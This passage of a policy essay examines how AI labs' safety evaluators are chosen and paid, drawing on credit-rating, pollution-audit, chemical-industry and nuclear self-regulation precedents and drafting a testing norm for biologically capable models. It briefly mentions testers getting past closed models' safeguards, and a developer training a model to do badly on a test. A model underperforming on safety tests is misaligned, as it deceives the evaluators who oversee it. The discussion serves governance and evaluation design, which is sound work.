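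Accenture's arrangement with Anthropic resembles the old system, in which the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. METR takes no fee, so paying evaluators centrally would change little in its case. But Anthropic chose METR, and nobody rechecks METR's findings. A second team with the same access could repeat a random sample of METR's work.

Back-checking an AI evaluation would be harder than re-measuring factory smoke. Gujarat had a legal limit and an instrument to measure emissions, whereas METR warns that much of the evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations. Two honest teams could disagree about how fast AI is speeding up research, but they should agree on whether Anthropic waited 14 days before using a new model in research, or reported every break-in. Back-checks would therefore work best for testing whether a lab kept its promises.

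Gujarat also had a regulator that could punish factories. A truthful report on an AI lab reaches the public, and perhaps investors, but nobody has to act on it.

### Who pays for a credit rating

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Until about 1970, American investors paid for ratings by subscribing to the agencies' publications. Moody's then began to charge the companies whose bonds it rated, and Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974.

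John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie studied the period between those dates in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012). While only Moody's charged the companies, it gave the same bonds higher ratings on average than Standard & Poor's did. After Standard & Poor's began charging them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared, without any need for bribes.

The rating agencies had argued, as an AI evaluator might, that their reputations would keep them honest. In 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to thousands of securities built from mortgages, and it later downgraded 83% of them. The US Senate voted in 2010 for a board that would assign agencies to certain new securities, much as the researchers assigned auditors in Gujarat. Congress reduced this to a study, and the regulator never set up the board. So issuers still choose and pay the agencies, even after a financial crisis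 for which the agencies were partly to blame.

### Other ways to choose an evaluator

Government testers don't depend on the labs for payment, because taxpayers fund them. Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models from the large labs and, in July, Moonshot's Kimi K3. But both developed through voluntary agreements with the labs, and governments have interests too. Hashim reports that in June 2026 the White House told OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 and approved early customers one at a time, before it had defined any standard for a safe release. The same month, Google called for government-supervised audits. A developer in Paris or Shenzhen may consider an American agency no more neutral than an American company.

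Another proposal is for a state to license private auditors and let each lab pick one, as California's SB 813 would have done for certifiers. Licensing can keep out incompetent auditors, but it doesn't remove the incentive to please the client. Gujarat's regulator had approved the auditors who misreported. A licensing law would do more if it also took the choice of auditor away from the lab.

Anthropic accepts part of this argument. It says it is paying Accenture directly because the work is urgent, and that in the long run the money "should come from pooled or government sources", according to The Straits Times. A pool could charge each company above a coverage threshold in proportion to its revenue, so that independent developers paid nothing. The labs would have to stay off the board that spends the money, or they would still be choosing their evaluators indirectly.

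There may be too few evaluators for random assignment to make much difference. Barnes says METR has struggled to hire researchers despite the money it has raised, Business Standard reports. With only a handful of qualified groups, each would expect to return to the same lab every few years. Labs would also worry that evaluators might leak their secrets to rivals. METR had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key to publicly available models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

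None of these arrangements gives independent developers a say in who does the evaluating. Anthropic is in early discussions with Hugging Face about an evaluating role. Hugging Face's business is open-weight models, so its bias is the opposite of the closed labs'. If its staff examined an unreleased model and agreed that the weights should stay private, a sceptical developer would have better reason to believe them than to believe Anthropic or METR. She should discount a finding that the danger was exaggerated, since that would suit Hugging Face's business.

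Open-model developers could also help choose evaluators without doing the evaluations themselves. In some commercial arbitrations, each side strikes the names it can't accept from a list, and the arbitrator comes from those that remain. Groups such as EleutherAI and Mozilla could strike names from a list of evaluators alongside the labs, and a lottery could assign one of the rest to each lab. The rules would need to limit the number of strikes, since the two sides might otherwise remove every qualified evaluator. The labs would also have to accept an evaluator they hadn't picked, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has yet offered to do.

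## What would make safety norms credible to independent developers?

Even a universally trusted evaluator could tell an independent developer how dangerous a model is, but not why she should be the one to give something up. She would also want to know that the people asking are serious, that the rule doesn't just suit them, and that she has the resources to follow it. Safety norms would be more credible if those calling for restraint made sacrifices first, open and closed models faced the same test, independent developers helped write the rules, outsiders could check the evidence, and developers received help as well as prohibitions.

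### Paying before asking

Sacks proposed this condition when he told Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead" and slow down. He promised them "goodwill for the next conversation" if they did, as The Tribune reports, and said a refusal would prove the charge of regulatory capture. His test addresses the allegation that the labs are pretending to be afraid.

A costly signal is an act that shows sincerity because an insincere actor would find it too burdensome. The economist Michael Spence described the mechanism in 1973, using education as his example. If studying is much harder for less productive workers than for more productive ones, employers can use a degree to identify the more productive workers, even if it teaches nothing useful.

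The price of restraint has to fall within a certain range to show that a lab's fears are real. Suppose being believed is worth $400 million to any lab, in customers, recruits and friendly rules, and a lab with real fears values preventing harm at another $300 million. Then only a lab with real fears would pay between $400 million and $700 million.

| Cost of a delay | Lab with feigned fears | Lab with real fears | What an outsider learns |
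|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | Delays | Delays | Nothing |
| $500 million | Refuses | Delays | Whether the fear is real |
| $800 million | Refuses | Refuses | Nothing |

A delay is weaker evidence of sincerity when the lab also benefits from it. If the $500 million delay saves the lab $200 million in lawsuits, its net cost is $300 million, and the cynical lab delays too. Sacks argues in the same post that slowing down would spare the labs lawsuits and please their customers. If he is right, a cynical lab would also slow down, so refusing would be little evidence of cynicism. His promise of goodwill weakens the test further by increasing the reward for pretending.

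The labs' delays in 2026 are hard to place in this table because outsiders know little about what the labs lost by waiting or what side benefits they gained. Developers also differ in how much they give up by holding back a model. Six weeks is a small part of Anthropic's year, but a student who withholds the one model that might have made her name gives up most of what she hoped to gain.

A lab that slows down alone may also hand its lead to a rival, as Amodei says. It could make a sacrifice that doesn't have this drawback, for example by accepting more liability. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, points out that the European Union treats stand-alone software as a product under strict liability from 9 December 2026. Under strict liability, victims have to show that a defect harmed them, but not that the maker was careless. The rules exempt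 free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so they would spare most hobbyists.

A lab that asked the US Congress for the same rules would take on a large expense without imposing one on independent developers. By contrast, OpenAI supported a shield against liability in Illinois. Amodei's November outline would leave ordinary liability in place, which is better but adds no new cost for Anthropic.

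A lab can show that it is sincere by making sacrifices, but this doesn't show that it should set the terms, because a sincere lab that is ahead can still ask for a rule that keeps it there. Karpf makes this objection to Amodei, whose company had just had two profitable quarters in a row while beating OpenAI.

### The same test for open and closed models

If a rule restricts models because their weights are public, critics can fairly say that "responsible" has come to mean "closed". A rule that applies to any model that shows a dangerous ability in tests, whether or not its weights are public, would answer that criticism.

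Both sides of the July dispute over open weights favoured testing. Amodei, writing for Anthropic, said any extra risk from open models should "emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". The Microsoft letter objected to "assuming that closed systems are safer by default".

Testing what a model can do also avoids a weakness of rules based on training compute. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* notes that many such rules would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from further training after the main run. A test would also spare most independent developers without the need for a revenue exemption. The rules would not apply to someone who adapts a small model to write poetry, but a small firm with a dangerous model would still be covered.

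In Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), Sacks tells the labs to stop pretending they need evaluators to police competitors "who aren't even at the frontier". But a model behind the frontier can still be dangerous, as GLM-5.3 is if its hacking skill really comes close to that of Mythos.

The more serious objection is that models held to the same rules may not pose the same risk. Suppose an open model and a closed one get the same score in testing, and criminals then learn to misuse both, doing $1 million of damage a month with each. The closed model's developer notices after two months and withdraws it, which limits the damage to $2 million. Nobody can withdraw the open model, so criminals use it for two years, until better tools replace it, and do $24 million of damage. The difference would be much smaller if criminals could already download something similar, which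 is why marginal risk matters here.

A fair rule would therefore judge every model by how much a determined attacker could do with it in the form its maker releases. Testers would try to get past a closed model's safeguards using the access customers have. They would retrain an open-weight model before testing it, because attackers can do that. Open-weight models would fail more often, and some of their makers would still consider the rule biased against them.

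A test, though, leaves those makers ways to comply, which a duty to recall weights does not. They can filter dangerous material out of the training data, publish a weaker version, or delay releasing the weights while defenders prepare. Amodei also mentions "modular training" as a promising way to make open models safer. This research broadly aims to keep hazardous knowledge in a separable part of a model.

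The people who write the test would have a great deal of power, since their questions and pass marks would determine which models fail. A developer might train a model to do badly on the test. If only American developers took the test, it would not protect anyone from models published elsewhere. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global and include China, though he thinks this may be possible for biological weapons because China has its own reasons to fear them.

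### A say in the rule

Some independent developers object to where a safety norm comes from as much as to what it requires. Helping to write the rule would give developers who see the labs and their evaluators as a single network somewhere to take complaints.

Some of the best evidence on what makes norms credible comes from communities that share resources they could easily ruin. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared communities that had looked after shared fisheries, pastures and irrigation water, some for centuries, with others that had failed. In the successful ones, most people affected by the rules could help change them. Members monitored one another or appointed monitors who answered to them, and penalties for a first offence were mild.

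One of her cases was the inshore fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where about 100 fishers had been fighting over the best fishing sites. Over roughly a decade from the early 1970s, a local cooperative worked out a solution. Each September, the fishers listed the usable sites, which an official in the capital would probably not have known, and drew lots for them. Every boat then moved one site east each day until January and one site west each day until May, so everyone had a turn at the good sites. The fishers enforced the system themselves, since anyone whose turn it was at a good site had a strong reason to defend it.

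Independent developers also know things that rule-makers may not, such as which precautions are possible for someone who only adapts a company's model. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, complains that legislators may have written many American AI laws without consulting labs of all sizes. He recommends collecting data on whether a law works and having it expire unless legislators renew it, so that a rule that burdens people more than intended doesn't stay in force through neglect.

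Open developers have already written their own norms. BigScience, a collaboration of more than 1,000 volunteer researchers coordinated by Hugging Face, published the language model BLOOM in 2022 under a licence that forbade a list of harmful uses, on terms the volunteers had worked out among themselves. The framework by Concordia AI and Z.AI goes further by covering when to delay or withhold weights.

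Other efforts brought open developers together with large companies. In the Columbia Convening, more than 45 people from universities, companies, governments and campaign groups worked together for six weeks and produced a research agenda and surveys of safety tools and content filters. These were useful, but they did not settle when to withhold a model, which is the question that divides developers from the labs.

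The Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded in 2016 by companies including Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft, did take up that question. Its guidance on model release, published for comment in October 2023, matched precautions to a model's ability and how its maker planned to release it, and advised starting with restricted access for the most capable models. In 2024 it held a workshop on open models with the software-hosting company GitHub, and then described separate duties for those who train models, adapt them, host them or build products with them. This division helps independent developers because it doesn't make a hobbyist responsible for what only the original trainer can do.

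Meetings on safety norms mostly attract people whose employers pay them to attend. The millions of people who use Hugging Face have no elected representatives, and a seat for "the open community" could easily go to Meta or Nvidia, leaving hobbyists with one set of large companies in place of another. Holding elections among people who have published models, limiting the seats any one company can hold, and accepting written comments so that people don't have to travel would reduce this risk.

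Ostrom's comparison also has a limit that meetings can't remove. Fishers who overfish ruin their own livelihood, but a developer who publishes a dangerous model mostly endangers strangers. Independent developers do share the freedom to publish, and they could all lose it after a disaster caused by one open-weight model.

### Evidence that outsiders can check

Critics can easily dismiss a warning as advertising if nobody can check it. By publishing tests, labs can answer both the claim that they feign their fears and the milder claim that they exaggerate them, but only if those tests could also produce reassuring results. Amodei accepts this condition, and Frazier quotes him as saying that the hunt for evidence must be honest enough that "it could also turn up evidence of a lack of danger". A lab could show that its search is honest by announcing, before a test, which result would make it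 withdraw its call for restraint.

Anyone can repeat a test on an open-weight model, but closed models are harder to test because the labs' terms of service usually forbid attempts to get round safeguards, which safety researchers need to make. In 2024 Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and others proposed a "safe harbor", a promise by AI companies not to sue researchers or close their accounts for testing models in good faith. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

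Computer security offers a precedent for a safe harbor. For years researchers could face prosecution for looking for flaws in other people's systems. In May 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring charges under the main anti-hacking law against people doing security research in good faith. A safe harbor for AI research would also have to forbid labs from secretly limiting what a model will do for researchers, as Anthropic reportedly did with Fable 5. Such limits could spoil researchers' results even if the lab closed no accounts.

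Embedded evaluators mainly check whether a company keeps its promises. They can't replace hundreds of independent researchers, because there are only a handful of them and the company decides whom to admit.

Biology is the hardest case, because publishing the evidence that a model can help make a pathogen might mean publishing part of the method. Testers could keep the questions secret but publish how much the model helped and how they measured it. Vetted specialists, including some whom open developers trust and helped choose, could then inspect the questions. Those developers would still have to rely on the specialists' word.

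### Help as well as prohibition

Many developers couldn't follow a demanding norm even if they believed in it. The 2,880 chip-hours that EleutherAI needed to filter its training data would cost about $8,600 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, which is a trivial expense for a large lab but a significant one for a student.

Paying for rivals' testing and filtering would be a good answer to the allegation that the labs want to raise those rivals' costs, since a lab would gain nothing from costs it covered itself. An offer to pay is also a costly signal, and a lab can make one on its own.

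Several organisations already provide tools. Britain's AI Security Institute has given away Inspect, its software for testing models, since May 2024. Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox backed ROOST, a non-profit that started in February 2025 to build free safety tools for online services. Neither project covers a student's computing costs. The Microsoft letter's signatories asked policymakers to expand access to compute and to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools. Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon, which all signed, could have provided much of this themselves.

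Helping independent developers can make them dependent. If the help comes as free credits on Anthropic's service, the developer becomes a customer, and Anthropic decides when the credits end. Cash from a fund that the labs don't control would be better. Some help is also dangerous. A precise test of how well a model assists with pathogens would be useful to somebody trying to make the model better at it, and a shared collection of the material filtered out of training data would be worse. Developers could instead receive the filtered data and send their models to trusted testers, so that neither the test questions nor the removed material would have to circulate.

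### Chemical companies and nuclear operators

Two American attempts at industry self-regulation suggest what the five conditions leave out. In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people didn't distinguish between good and bad companies. In 1989 the industry's main trade association introduced Responsible Care, codes that every member had to adopt. Nash, who has compared such codes, finds them only in industries that the public thinks unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. The public now sees AI companies in roughly the same way.

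The codes included more than 100 practices but no target for pollution. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive, which no outsider had to verify. One board member described the association's approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and during the programme's first decade it expelled nobody for breaking the codes.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, reduced pollution. American law required factories to report their toxic emissions, so they had data on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared each factory with others of similar size that made similar products. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to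 be members. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members in the main analysis, but there was no significant difference in a stricter analysis that allowed for fixed differences between firms.

The industry cut its toxic emissions by nearly half in those years, so a trade association could have pointed to real progress. But King and Lenox found that only non-members had started to improve faster than before.

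Companies with the worst pollution problems may have joined for help, which would make the programme look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to allow for this by using the characteristics of a company's other plants to predict whether it would join. They studied 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001 and found no reduction in pollution from membership. In some versions of the analysis, members' plants emitted 7% to 9% more toxic air pollution for their size than comparable plants. Plants were cutting their emissions by about 6% a year, so joining would have cancelled about a year's reduction.

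Responsible Care met the condition about help, since the association ran workshops, spread good practice, and offered to assist members that were falling behind. But joining was as easy for a careless company as for a careful one, so membership was a poor signal of care, and outsiders could not use the self-assessments to tell the two apart. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen" and add that a member could point to its membership after an accident as proof of good intentions. A safety badge that developers awarded to their own models on Hugging Face would have the same weakness.

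King and Lenox also explain why the chemical companies were unlike the communities in Ostrom's book. Overfishing hurts fishers directly, but pollution hurt the companies only by damaging their reputation, which a trade association can protect by influencing public opinion. Independent developers are in a similar position. If the only danger they share is a crackdown, they may put more effort into preventing the crackdown than into preventing the harm.

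The industry responded that it had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle (2002). Both studies cover years before that change, so they don't show whether verification worked.

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO inspects and grades every plant and lets the chief executives see one another's grades. Unlike Responsible Care, it had a government regulator behind it. King and Lenox report that INPO twice passed its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. By the industry's figures, automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one per reactor a year by the mid-1990s. The commission was also tightening its own supervision, so the decline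 can't be attributed to INPO alone.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) would not have satisfied a sceptical outsider, because its reports are confidential and the operators run it themselves. It was effective among its members partly because there were few of them, they hardly competed, and one bad accident could have closed every plant. *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) makes the general point that one firm's failure often harms the whole industry, which tempts each firm to leave the effort of preventing failures to others.

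Like nuclear operators, the large labs are few and exposed to one another's accidents, but they compete much harder. They need a regulator that can punish them. Independent developers are too numerous and scattered to inspect, so their norm has to persuade them, though it could still carry mild penalties. For example, a hosting site could hide a model until its developer documents it, and remove it only after repeated refusals. *Policing Pollution* (Cunningham 1994) reached a related conclusion about chemicals. It examined the weaknesses of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, and recommended that government, industry and outside groups share regulation.

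### Redrafting a norm about biology

Suppose the large labs proposed this norm: "Responsible developers do not publish the weights of models with advanced biological capabilities." A sceptical developer would notice that it covers only open-weight models, doesn't define "advanced", and requires nothing of the labs proposing it. A version that met all five conditions and added mild penalties might read as follows (the numbers are invented).

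1. Before release, every developer runs a free screening test, which takes an hour on one rented chip. A model that scores below 40 out of 100 needs nothing more.
2. A model that scores 40 or more goes to outside testers. They measure how many steps of a difficult laboratory procedure people without training can plan correctly with its help. They attack a closed model through its safeguards and retrain an open-weight model first.
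3. If those people get more than 25% of the steps right, the developer doesn't offer the model to the public in any form until a changed version passes. Vetted researchers may use it in the meantime.
4. The large labs follow these rules for a year before asking anyone else to, and publish every score, including the failures.
5. A panel sets the pass marks and hears appeals. People who have published open-weight models elect half its members, and no company has more than one seat. The rules lapse after two years unless the panel renews them.
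6. A second team repeats one test in five. Specialists chosen by both halves of the panel may inspect the secret questions, and researchers who probe a released model in good faith keep their accounts.
7. The large labs pay into a fund, which the panel controls, for testing, filtering and retraining by developers with little revenue.
8. Hosting sites hide untested models that score 40 or more, and remove them if the developer refuses testing. A public register lists models that developers have held back, so that others can see that people follow the norm.

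A university group adapts a model to summarise medical records. The model scores 12 on the screening test, and the group publishes it the same afternoon. A start-up's open-weight model for designing proteins scores 55. After the testers retrain it, people using it get 30% of the steps right, so the start-up holds it back. The fund pays to filter the training data and train the model again. People using the new version get 15% right, and the start-up publishes the weights two months late.

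Meanwhile, a large lab brings a more capable closed model to the testers. People using it without safeguards would score 60%, but the testers score only 8% with the safeguards on, so the lab sells it at once. The start-up may resent this, since a model more capable in biology than its own went on sale first. But if somebody breaks the safeguards next month, the lab has to withdraw the model the same day. If the start-up still thinks the marks favour closed models, it can appeal to a panel on which the lab has one vote.
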